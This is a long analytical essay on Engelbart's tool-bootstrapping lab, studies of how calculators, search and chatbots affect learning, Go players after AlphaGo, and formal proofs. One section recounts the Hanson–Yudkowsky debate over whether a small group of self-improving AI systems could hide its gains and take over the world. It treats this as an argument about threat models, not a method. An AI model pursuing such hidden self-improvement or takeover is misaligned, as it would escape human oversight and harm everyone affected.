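Engelbart wanted to improve the whole H-LAM/T system, his name for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He doubted that intelligence limited what people of his day could achieve. He thought improving the system might bring gains comparable to those in travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. Chollet made a similar claim 55 years later, writing that people's surroundings hold them back more than their brains do.

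Engelbart used the example of a writing machine to explain why one new tool might have a wide effect. The machine, a fast electric typewriter with a stylus, would retype any typed line the user ran the stylus over. At first this would only save her some copying. But because a new draft would take little effort, she could write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. She could then handle more complicated arguments, and might start keeping files of passages to reuse, which would let her change her working methods again.

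Engelbart described a person's abilities as a hierarchy, in which writing a memo depends on planning and composing, which depend on simpler skills, down to making a pencil stroke. A change at one level allows changes above and below it. In slides for a discussion group, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2015) thought this division was clever because it shows how a trivial-looking tool can matter a great deal. He doubted, though, that handling symbols matters most. He said that someone deeply committed to a problem often achieves more with bad tools than an uncommitted person does with excellent ones.

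Engelbart could not yet demonstrate his idea with a computer, so he showed the effect of a worse tool instead. He tied a pencil to a brick and had someone write with it. Nelson (1974), in *Computer Lib/Dream Machines*, called the result "dreadful". Engelbart wrote in a figure caption in *Augmenting Human Intellect* that the aim was to "de-augment" the writer. The writer had the same brain and knowledge of spelling as with an ordinary pencil, so the tool accounted for all the difference in performance. People who had nothing better than a brick to write with would presumably take fewer notes and attempt fewer long calculations. But the test only measured the effect of a worse tool, so it can't show how much a tool better than a pencil would help.

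### Building tools with the tools

Engelbart's strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to help achieve later ones. He recommended starting with computer programming, so the people who built the system would be the first to benefit from it. He called this bootstrapping. It has the form of recursive self-improvement, but people would improve by changing their tools, vocabulary and habits, not their brains. Engelbart argued that the work could begin before anyone understood how thinking works, and that better problem-solving would then help with the rest (Bardini and Friedewald, *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, 2002).

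With growing support from military agencies and NASA, Engelbart built up a laboratory, the Augmentation Research Center, at the Stanford Research Institute in California. By 1969 he had a team of about thirty and a working computer program, the oN-Line System or NLS, which the team used to write, edit, program and plan their own work. They could link one document to another, as people now do on the web. Engelbart also conceived the first mouse, a small device that rolled on the desk to point at things on the screen, and the engineer Bill English built it. The user's other hand could enter commands by pressing combinations of five keys, like chords on a piano.

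On 9 December 1968 Engelbart showed the system to more than a thousand computer specialists in San Francisco. For ninety minutes they watched him edit text on a screen, follow links, share documents and talk to colleagues by live video. Most had never seen any of this before. Charles Irby, who later worked for Engelbart, remembered it as one of the most impressive things he had ever seen. Computer scientists now sometimes call the demonstration "the mother of all demos".

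NLS still served mainly one person at a time. David Evans, a student of Engelbart's, complained in his 1969 dissertation that it supported a monologue and did little to help people work together. Engelbart thought the ARPANET, which would connect computers across the country, could remedy this. In 1967 he had volunteered his laboratory as the network's information centre, to the annoyance of his staff. He hoped that people who came for information would stay to use NLS and form the larger community he needed for the next stage of bootstrapping.

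Between 1969 and 1971, Engelbart's team added on-screen windows, electronic mail and the Journal to its computer system. The Journal was a permanent, searchable record of everything team members chose to submit, and they filed more than 30,000 entries in five years. Historians know a good deal about the laboratory's decline because its staff argued about it there.

### How the laboratory came apart

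Few of the network's users wanted the new way of working that Engelbart was offering. When he asked other ARPA-funded researchers what the information centre should do, some saw little need for it and others wanted it to set common standards. Most thought of it as a library. Simpler mail programs soon met the users' needs, and nobody outside the laboratory adopted NLS's mail or the Journal. In January 1972 Richard Watson, one of Engelbart's staff, wrote in an internal memo that people at a network meeting had treated the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke".

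Meanwhile the laboratory was losing the people who had built NLS. In 1970 Xerox opened the well-funded Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) nearby. Robert Taylor, who had paid for much of Engelbart's work while at NASA and ARPA, soon led its computer laboratory. English and several other senior members of Engelbart's team moved to PARC in 1970 and 1971, and according to the Computer History Museum, people joked bitterly that Engelbart was running a training programme for it.

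In January 1972 Engelbart began experimenting on the organisation itself by dividing his staff into four groups that had to meet for at least two hours a week. He meant the groups to represent all the staff and to help both them and the organisation develop, separately from the departments that pursued the laboratory's goals. At first the members mostly talked about personal matters, such as raising children, philosophies of life and hippies. When they discussed the laboratory, they complained that Engelbart developed ideas alone and then surprised everyone with them. In July the chairman of the committee that ran the groups wrote, "Frankly we don't know what the hell is going on." A consultant reported a clash of values that nobody would acknowledge and an unusually dominant leader.

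One group invited a speaker from Erhard Seminars Training (EST), a self-help business that had begun offering courses the year before. Engelbart offered to pay half the fee for any staff who wanted to attend, and later sat on EST's board. Bardini and Friedewald think the episode damaged his standing and divided the staff. Their evidence here is weaker, because the Journal has little on what happened next and they rely on a book in which the computer scientist Jacques Vallée told the story with the names changed. Vallée stood by his account in a later interview. Bernstein (2024), in *Bootstrapping*, a review of Bardini's book of the same name, is uncomfortable with this reliance but notes that the laboratory's own records support much of the history.

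ARPA stopped funding the laboratory in 1974. Three years later the institute sold NLS to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare renamed the system Augment. Engelbart moved to Tymshare with it and retired in 1986. Logitech, a mouse manufacturer, later gave him office space to continue his work.

### What the usual explanations explain

NLS was hard to learn, had obscure commands, and ran slowly over the early network. Designers at PARC kept the mouse but replaced the five-key chords with an ordinary keyboard and built a system that beginners could use. The web spread quickly twenty years later partly because anyone could learn it in minutes. The difficulty and slowness of NLS help explain why outsiders rejected it, but they don't explain why the laboratory failed to pull ahead of everyone else, since its own staff had mastered the system and used it every day.

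Losing staff and money certainly hurt Engelbart's laboratory, whose technical contribution to the ARPANET slowed sharply in 1972, after the departures and during the group experiments. But money alone would probably not have saved his plan. PARC had plenty of money and some of the same people, and its attempt to build its own version of NLS also failed. As a result, PARC's work lost much of what Engelbart cared about, including links between documents and an emphasis on collaboration.

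The group experiments may have been the laboratory's least important problem. Some PARC researchers also took EST courses, and Alan Kay, one of PARC's leading scientists, told Bardini that the freewheeling Californian atmosphere had helped people to invent things. A more serious problem seems to have been that the laboratory was trying to do research and provide a public service on the same system, as Watson wrote in 1973. Each improvement to NLS disrupted the service, and the staff saw users' needs in terms of what NLS could do. Bardini and Friedewald similarly argue that a laboratory that succeeds by building for itself has to change its whole idea of the user when it starts to build for others, and that few organisations manage this.

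These explanations are more about the laboratory's end than the years when it was flourishing, and Bardini and Friedewald give no figures for how much faster its programmers worked with NLS than without it. If each version of NLS had made the team much better at building the next, its lead over other laboratories should have widened during those years. Signs of this are hard to see, but the staff losses began only two years after the 1968 demonstration, which left little time for such a lead to show.

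### Hanson's question

In November 2008 Robin Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in his argument with Yudkowsky about an intelligence explosion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published their posts as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes the tools in a group can be used to improve one another. UberTool plans to find such a group, hide the improvements and keep improving its tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He thought bursts of mutual improvement usually fade quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

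He pointed out that Engelbart had come closer to this plan than anyone else he knew of, though Engelbart never claimed that his team might take over the world. Engelbart understood very early that computers were unusually good at helping people make better computer tools, knew in detail what those tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet his tools did not seem to make the team extremely productive, "even at the task of improving their tools".

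Hanson doubted that Engelbart had merely missed a key idea. He thought that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have made little difference to Engelbart, because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a small group of AI systems to improve itself rapidly and take over the world if UberTool could not.

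### Yudkowsky's mouse

Yudkowsky's first answer was that a computer mouse is not recursive enough. He allowed that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage on various problems, but it would not write better software by itself, and every advance would still take a lot of human labour. If each click of the mouse had instead raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, he wrote, a few dozen clicks would have made Engelbart better at designing the next mouse and at everything else, and there might have been "a situation on our hands".

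Hanson found the 10% hard to believe. He asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only that much more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that most of the gain in office work did not count towards k.

In a longer post he argued that Engelbart had underestimated how much thinking is hidden. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would then be 2%, because a computer that moves paragraphs around doesn't help with the hidden processes that produce good sentences and arguments. In Yudkowsky's terms, k was far below 1. He also thought Engelbart had imagined users as able as himself, and that no software could turn an average person into an Engelbart.

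A small group is also limited because it gets most of its progress from outside. If a team produces only 1% of the advances it uses, Yudkowsky calculated, making the team 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Even if that first gain of 50% led to further gains of 10% and 1%, the team would be only about two-thirds more productive, and an outside world with a thousand times as many people would still produce far more. Engelbart had to buy his computers and electricity from other companies, and his team's inventions could not improve those unless he shared them.

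Unlike the other explanations, Yudkowsky's account explains why the loop was weak even while the laboratory was flourishing. But the tenfold overestimate is a supposition, and he admitted that he was "reading heavily between the lines" of a single paper. Licklider's record suggests otherwise. If preparation took 85% of his time, a machine that did most of it would have brought him to his next question much sooner, whether the question was about hearing or about computers. Engelbart also expected his writing machine not only to speed up typing but to change how people drafted and what arguments they could manage. Yudkowsky did not address that claim, and Engelbart never measured the effect.

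Yudkowsky answered that the case would be different if UberTool were itself a mind. It could then take over more and more of the outside world's work, instead of speeding up a few people who do a small part of it. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should be so much more independent than a team improving its own tools. We can't settle this from Engelbart's history, because people did all the inventing in his laboratory.

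### Success on a larger scale

Several readers of the exchange thought both men had misjudged the outcome. One wrote that the internet, Google and the rest of modern computing are the tool Engelbart wanted, and that nobody could design the next generation of processors without the current one. On this view, the loop of using computers to build better computers worked, but across a whole industry instead of in one laboratory.

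Yudkowsky largely agreed about the facts. He wrote that Engelbart had achieved much of what he set out to do, since the computer mouse came into use around the world, but that the gains had spread slowly and merged into ordinary economic growth. He did not think using computers to make computers was enough to keep k above 1, even for a team that made its own chips.

The part of the plan that spread was also probably not the part that mattered to Engelbart. The Computer History Museum judges that his influence has been greatest in the areas he cared about least. Billions of people have used a mouse, which was an accessory to NLS. But for about twenty years from the late 1970s, most personal computers were not connected to one another, and the web began with much simpler links than NLS had and almost no way for readers to edit what they read. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to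 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* maintains that people have barely begun to realise the potential of his framework.

According to Bernstein, who talked with Engelbart at several conferences, Engelbart welcomed the possibility that such work might lead to an intelligence explosion. He thought that if one was coming, people should face it with better tools for thinking.

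## Calculators, search engines and chatbots: what is left when the device is taken away

Engelbart left no measurements of what his staff could still do without a computer. Other researchers have since measured this in pupils, students and professionals who use devices for part of a mental task. Most of them take the device away for a final test and compare its users with people who never had it. These tests check a fear that goes back to Plato's worry about writing.

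### Calculators in the classroom

A calculator takes over more of a calculation than paper does. A pupil multiplying on paper still has to know the multiplication table, while with a calculator she only has to know that she should multiply. A pupil who always used a calculator might never learn the table.

Researchers began testing how calculators affect learning in the 1970s. Typically, some classes used calculators in mathematics lessons and others did not, and everyone took tests before and after. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (Roberts, 1980), a review of 34 such studies, found that the calculator classes became better at computation, especially when they could also use calculators in the test. It found little evidence that they understood mathematical ideas better.

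If pupils do better only when they have a calculator in the test, they have improved only their performance with the tool. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies, many of which did not allow calculators in the test. Pupils of average ability who had used calculators in lessons still generally did better than others at both computation and problem solving. The exception was the fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten. Average pupils in that grade who had not used calculators in lessons were slightly better at computation, though the calculator group was still better at solving problems.

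Ellington's dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), combined 53 studies. Dessart supervised it, so it was not an entirely independent check. In the version Ellington published in 2003, calculators improved pupils' skills when the tests allowed calculators. When the tests did not, the results were mixed, but she found no harm.

Most of these classes used calculators alongside ordinary lessons in written arithmetic, so the pupils still practised the steps the calculator could have done for them. This may also explain the fourth-grade exception, since many children that age are only just learning long multiplication and division. The studies can't show what happens when adults stop calculating altogether, which is one suggested reason for the fall in Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic scores.

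### Remembering where to look

In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* on how people remember things they expect to be able to look up. In one, people typed forty trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased recalled more. Telling people to remember the statements made no reliable difference.

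In another experiment, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders with generic names such as "facts" or "data". People remembered the right folder about twice as often as the statement. This comparison overstates how well people remember places, because they could guess the right folder one time in six but had almost no chance of guessing a statement.

In the experiment that other researchers tried hardest to repeat, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons, and then named the colour of words on a screen. Sparrow's team reported that people were slower to name the colour of words like "Google" after hard questions, perhaps because not knowing an answer had made them think of the internet.

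Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from the two journals. They took the first experiment with a significant result in each paper, which in Sparrow's was the colour-naming one. Sparrow's team did not answer their requests for materials. The replication tested 234 people and found no effect. Sparrow then objected that the original participants had to remember a new six-digit number with every word, while those in the replication remembered one number for a whole series. She also thought the computer words, which dated from 2006, were out of date.

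Guido Hesselmann tried to address these objections in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020). He used a new number for every word, never repeated a word, and first checked that his new words made people think of the internet. After hard questions, his participants took an average of 821 milliseconds to name the colour of internet words and 825 milliseconds for other words. His data were about five times as likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

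Hesselmann also found problems in the original paper. Its main result came from only four words (Google, Yahoo, Target and Nike), and each participant saw each word just once after each set of questions. The paper's supplement gave the number of participants as 46, which Sparrow's team first confirmed and later changed to 69. The published statistics fit neither number.

Neither replication repeated the memory experiments, which have held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found the effect again in people who had seen in a practice round that the computer saved files reliably, but not in people who had seen that it didn't. Clark and Chalmers had set a similar condition for Otto's notebook, which counted as part of his memory only if he trusted it.

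People therefore seem to stop memorising what they trust a device to keep, but their memory has not necessarily become worse. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second file better. The effect in Sparrow's study may also have little to do with the internet, which her participants did not use. The British Psychological Society pointed out at the time that writing the statements in a notebook, or telling them to a friend, might have had the same result.

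*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis, reports a moderate overall effect of searching the internet on memory and thinking. But it pools measures of recall, brain activity and people's confidence in their own memory, and the results range from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, so the average means little. None of this shows that years of searching make people worse at learning things they try to learn.

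### A thousand pupils in Turkey

A search engine finds what someone else has written, but the user still has to work out how it applies to the question. A chatbot can do that part too. The best-known test of how this affects learning is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey.

In each session a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised problems, and they then took an examination on the topic without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control group had only their textbooks and notes. A second group could also use GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, adds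 that teachers contributed to the tutor's design. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results, which are relative to the control group's scores:

| | Practice, with help | Examination, without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

Most pupils with GPT Base simply asked it for the answer. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, and pupils copied its mistakes without noticing them. Pupils with GPT Tutor had to try the problems and asked for help as they went.

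GPT Tutor more than doubled pupils' performance in practice but did not improve what they could do alone an hour or so later. It prevented the harm seen with GPT Base, but pupils with only a textbook did just as well in the examination. Pupils with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the examination.

The pupils may have done badly because GPT-4's mistakes taught them wrong methods. A 2026 model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but a later experiment suggests that correct answers can do similar harm.

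### Correct answers and lost practice

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a code library they had never used. Half could consult an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write correct code for the whole task. Everyone then took a quiz without it. Those who had the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant had finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

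Shen and Tamkin did the work with Anthropic, which sells a chatbot, so the result ran against the company's commercial interest. They also watched how people used the assistant. Participants who had it write everything scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain the ideas, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood that code, scored 65% or more. But the participants chose how to work, and more curious programmers may both ask more questions and learn more.

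*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which 1,222 people worked on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. About ten minutes of help from a chatbot made them do worse and give up sooner once they were on their own. Ten minutes is hardly long enough to destroy a skill, so the loss probably came from expecting to be given an answer. How long the effect lasts is a separate question.

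Other trials have found that chatbots help people learn. In 2025 Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported an experiment with 194 physics students at Harvard. Half of the students studied one topic at home with a tutor built on GPT-4 while the other half attended a class in which students solved problems together, and the groups swapped for a second topic. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. Their teachers had written the solutions in advance and instructed the tutor to reveal them one step at a time. Although the trial covered only two lessons at a highly selective university, it compared the tutor with good teaching rather than with a textbook.

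*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a trial in which 274 people practised mathematics problems. Those who could read help written by ChatGPT gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. Help written by human tutors was not significantly worse than ChatGPT's.

The age of the models may matter less than expected. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used the more capable GPT-4. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and the meta-analysis may have had too few studies to detect a modest difference. But in Turkey, the same model caused the harm under one set of instructions and not under another.

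### Brain activity and essays

In June 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which newspapers widely reported as evidence that chatbots damage the brain. In the study, 54 people wrote short essays in three sessions, some with GPT-4o, some with a search engine and some with neither, while electrodes on their scalps recorded electrical activity.

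The estimated links between activity in different parts of the brain were strongest in people who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used GPT-4o. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the GPT-4o group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

Only a fourth session tested how people did once the chatbot was taken away. Eighteen people came back and switched, so those who had used the chatbot wrote alone and those who had written alone used the chatbot. The former chatbot users showed weaker links than people who had written unaided throughout, which the researchers called a sign of "cognitive debt". But they were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so repeatedly. With about nine people in each group, a few unusual participants could also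 change the result.

In a 2026 comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues praised the researchers for collecting the data but recommended more conservative conclusions. They criticised the small sample, the analysis of the recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results, and a lack of detail that would make the work hard to reproduce. Weaker links during writing are also hard to interpret, as Dehaene's scans of readers were, because a brain that has less to do while a machine writes has not necessarily lost anything. The failure to quote is easier to understand, since people do not remember sentences they did not compose.

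### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of Go, the East Asian board game, have faced stronger machines since March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts a successor, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts who will win from the difference between two ratings. No human has passed 3,900. By the Elo formula, a player with that rating would beat AlphaGo Zero in about one game in 1,600.

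Go players study with such programs but may not use them in tournaments, so their tournament moves show what they retain. In 2023 Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Tom Griffiths used a superhuman program to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. For each position they compared the player's chance of winning after his own move with his chance after the program's preferred move. If the program's move would have given him 52% and his own gave him 49%, he lost three percentage points. By this measure the quality of human moves changed little for decades and rose after AlphaGo.

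Two other studies strengthen the case that the programs caused the rise. *Computers and chess masters* describes work by Choi and colleagues, who found that move quality was fairly stable until a free program of this kind appeared in early 2017. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Young players gained much more than older ones. In the other study, Korean players serving in the army without access to the programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Army life may also have limited the soldiers' training in other ways.

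Players might have got better by memorising the programs' openings. Human moves have matched the programs' moves more and more often since 2017, and Choi's team found the largest gains early in the game, where positions recur and memorising helps. Shin's team found that players also made more moves that had never appeared in earlier human games, and that these moves tended to be good. They took this as a sign that the programs had encouraged players to break with tradition and explore. But a player can copy a move from a program that no human has played before, so the increase in new moves doesn't show whether players were exploring or copying.

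An earlier study by Shin and others, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), gives better evidence that players understood something. At first, players had only AlphaGo's games to look at. Later, they had programs on their own computers that rated each possible move. Across 1.3 million moves, the professionals drew closer to the machine's level only after they could see these ratings. If copying were enough, AlphaGo's games should have helped. But a program at home also gives answers for many more positions, which would help someone who was only memorising.

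Players probably both memorized the program's openings and became better at judging positions themselves. Games of Go soon reach positions that nobody has seen before, so a player who knew only the openings would gain little once the game moved past them. A direct test would give players mid-game positions unlike any in the records. Either way, players got better at Go, but these studies did not test whether they got better at anything else.

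### Who does the step

A device seems to leave a skill behind when its user still does the step he or she is supposed to be learning. A Go player chooses every move of a game and learns afterwards which ones were bad. Most Turkish pupils with GPT Base never attempted the first step of a problem themselves. The programmers who questioned their assistant had not written the code, but they worked to understand it, and the quiz tested understanding. The abacus leaves a skill behind for the same reason. Its user moves every bead and can later imagine moving them, whereas a calculator shows only the answer, with no steps to imagine.

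The timing of help matters as well, though perhaps less. In 2023, Harsh Kumar and colleagues had about 1,200 people practise mathematics problems like those in American university entrance tests. Some saw only the correct answer, and others saw an explanation by GPT-4, either before or after they had tried the problem. The explanations improved scores on a later test, most for people who had tried the problem first, but also for those who read the explanation beforehand.

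Differences in motivation complicate any comparison between these groups. A professional's income depends on how he plays without the program, so he has a strong reason to study its judgements that a pupil who wants to finish a worksheet lacks.

In nearly all these experiments, the device kept people from acquiring a skill rather than eroding one they already had. The best evidence of erosion comes from Poland, where a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors who looked for growths in the bowel. Their hospitals introduced a system that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, which the doctors used in only some examinations. In examinations without it, the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the system was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, and a heavier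 workload or healthier patients could also have lowered the figure. If the system was the cause, it took only a few months to weaken a skill that these doctors had practised thousands of times.

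## Computer-assisted proof and mathematicians

Mathematicians have also handed parts of their work to computers. It matters to them whether anyone follows the computer's steps, because a proof is supposed to convince people that a statement is true and, ideally, show them why.

Mathematicians use computers in proofs in two ways. In a computer-assisted proof, people reduce a theorem to a calculation too long to do by hand, and a program does it. Anyone who accepts the theorem has to trust that program. In a formal proof, people or programs write every step in a strict logical language, and a program called a proof assistant checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The same proof assistant can check proofs of different theorems, so people can test it far more thoroughly than a program written for one problem.

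### The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie, a young Englishman colouring a map of the counties, asked whether four colours are always enough if neighbours must differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, completed a proof that followed Kempe's plan:

1. Suppose that some map needs five colours. Choose one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map.
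2. Count the sea as a country, and assume that exactly three countries meet at each corner. Give each country a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours. By a formula of Euler's, the scores always add up to 12. (On a cube, each of the six faces has four neighbours and scores 2.) Some country must therefore have five neighbours or fewer.
3. A country with three neighbours can't occur in the chosen map. Shrink it to a point, colour the rest with four colours, and put it back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so one is free. Kempe had a similar argument for four neighbours, but the one he gave for five was wrong.
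4. Appel and Haken therefore replaced the country with five neighbours by a list of larger clusters. They moved the scores between neighbouring countries by fixed rules, which leaves the total at 12, and showed that every map must contain a cluster from the list.
5. For each cluster, a computer checked that it could not occur in the smallest map either. This took a lot of calculation, because a ring of fourteen countries around a cluster can have 199,291 essentially different colourings.

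The list had 1,834 clusters, which Appel and Haken later cut to 1,482, and the computer ran for more than a thousand hours. Robin Wilson, who wrote a history of the problem, tells of a lecture at Berkeley where listeners over forty would not trust the computer and those under forty would not trust 700 pages of calculations done by hand. The part done by hand did contain an error, which a student named Ulrich Schmidt later found and Appel and Haken repaired.

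In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem, gave up and made their own, which used 633 clusters and still needed a computer. Georges Gonthier, at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, then formalised their version with Benjamin Werner in the proof assistant Coq and announced the result in 2005. He formalised the argument and the program together, so Coq also checked that the program did what the argument required. Nobody has had good reason to doubt the theorem since.

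The complaint that the proof teaches people little has lasted longer. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* reports interviews in which Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says that a conceptually clear proof is still missing.

### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, having done part of it with his student Samuel Ferguson. They reduced the problem to a finite number of arrangements around a single ball and used a computer to rule out anything denser by solving about 100,000 optimisation problems. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

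The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, appointed twelve referees to check Hales's proof. After four years their chairman, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". The journal published the part written for human readers in 2005.

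Hales had already decided to produce a formal proof, which he expected to take twenty years. He and 21 colleagues finished in August 2014, after about eleven years, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Checking one group of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Hales also reorganised the argument and published a list of errors in the original. None was fatal, but the referees had missed them in four years of reading.

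### What Peter Scholze learned

Few people doubted the theorems that Gonthier and Hales formalised. Peter Scholze, who had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, was less sure of one of his own. In December 2020 he asked for help on a blog run by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London. Scholze and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding part of the foundations of geometry and analysis, and much of their work depended on the theorem. Scholze had spent much of 2019 obsessed with its proof and suspected that nobody else had dared to go through the details.

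A group led by Johan Commelin took up the challenge, which Scholze had named the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They used Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), only one other person, Sebastian Ullrich, contributed code to Lean in its early years. By the end of May 2021 the group had formalised the part that worried Scholze most, and it finished the whole theorem in July 2022.

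Scholze wrote that when he issued the challenge, he did not understand why his argument worked. It moved a problem about the real numbers into a stranger number system, and he didn't know why this detour was necessary. To formalise the argument, the group had to work through some geometry of convex shapes, which have no dents. Scholze then realised that the detour turned a non-convex problem into a convex one. Commelin also found that a simpler construction could replace a deep result the proof had relied on.

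This gain in understanding would remain if Lean disappeared. It came because people had to spell out every step and ask Scholze about the ones they could not follow. Lean did not supply it directly, since it checks steps but does not explain them.

### A few lines of Lean

This short Lean proof shows that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

```lean
theorem odd_add_odd (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n) := by
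  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first line states the theorem for whole numbers m and n, and gives the labels hm and hn to the assumptions that they are odd. The next line uses the definition of "odd" to get a whole number a for which m = 2a + 1, and the third does the same for n. The last line supplies a + b + 1 as half of m + n, and uses a routine called omega to check the arithmetic. If the writer had put a + b instead, Lean would have reported an error.

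Lean checks proofs with a small core program called the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in the others. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the last three lines of the proof but still has to read the first line and know how Lean defines "odd" and "even".

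Writing formal proofs takes time. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) uses the term "de Bruijn factor" for the length of a formal proof divided by that of the human one. Tao found that splitting up the work made up for some of the extra time. In November 2023 he, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets of strings of 0s and 1s. They showed that if adding a set's strings in pairs produces at most K times as many strings as the set contains, then at most 2K¹² copies of a very regular set, no larger than the original, can cover the original set.

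Tao turned the paper into a "blueprint", an online document that divided the proof into small statements and showed which depended on which. Volunteers each picked a statement and proved it in Lean. About twenty people finished the proof in three weeks, and most of them didn't need to understand the whole argument. Tao could accept a proof from a stranger because Lean had checked it. When Jyun-Jie Liao showed that the 12 could be lowered to 11, the team changed the number and Lean flagged the few places where the old proof no longer worked.

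### The argument over proofs nobody reads

In 1979 three American computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs nobody reads are worth little. They were criticising program verification, in which people prove that a program meets its specification. They wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it, simplify it and use it elsewhere, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proof of a single program. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED".

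Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, likened the article by De Millo and his colleagues to a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. The history of the Kepler conjecture is a better reply, because a machine certified the proof after twelve experts could not do so by reading it. But De Millo and his colleagues were right that someone must still check the specification. This is easier in mathematics, where a theorem may take one line to state, than in software, where a specification can be as long and as faulty as the program.

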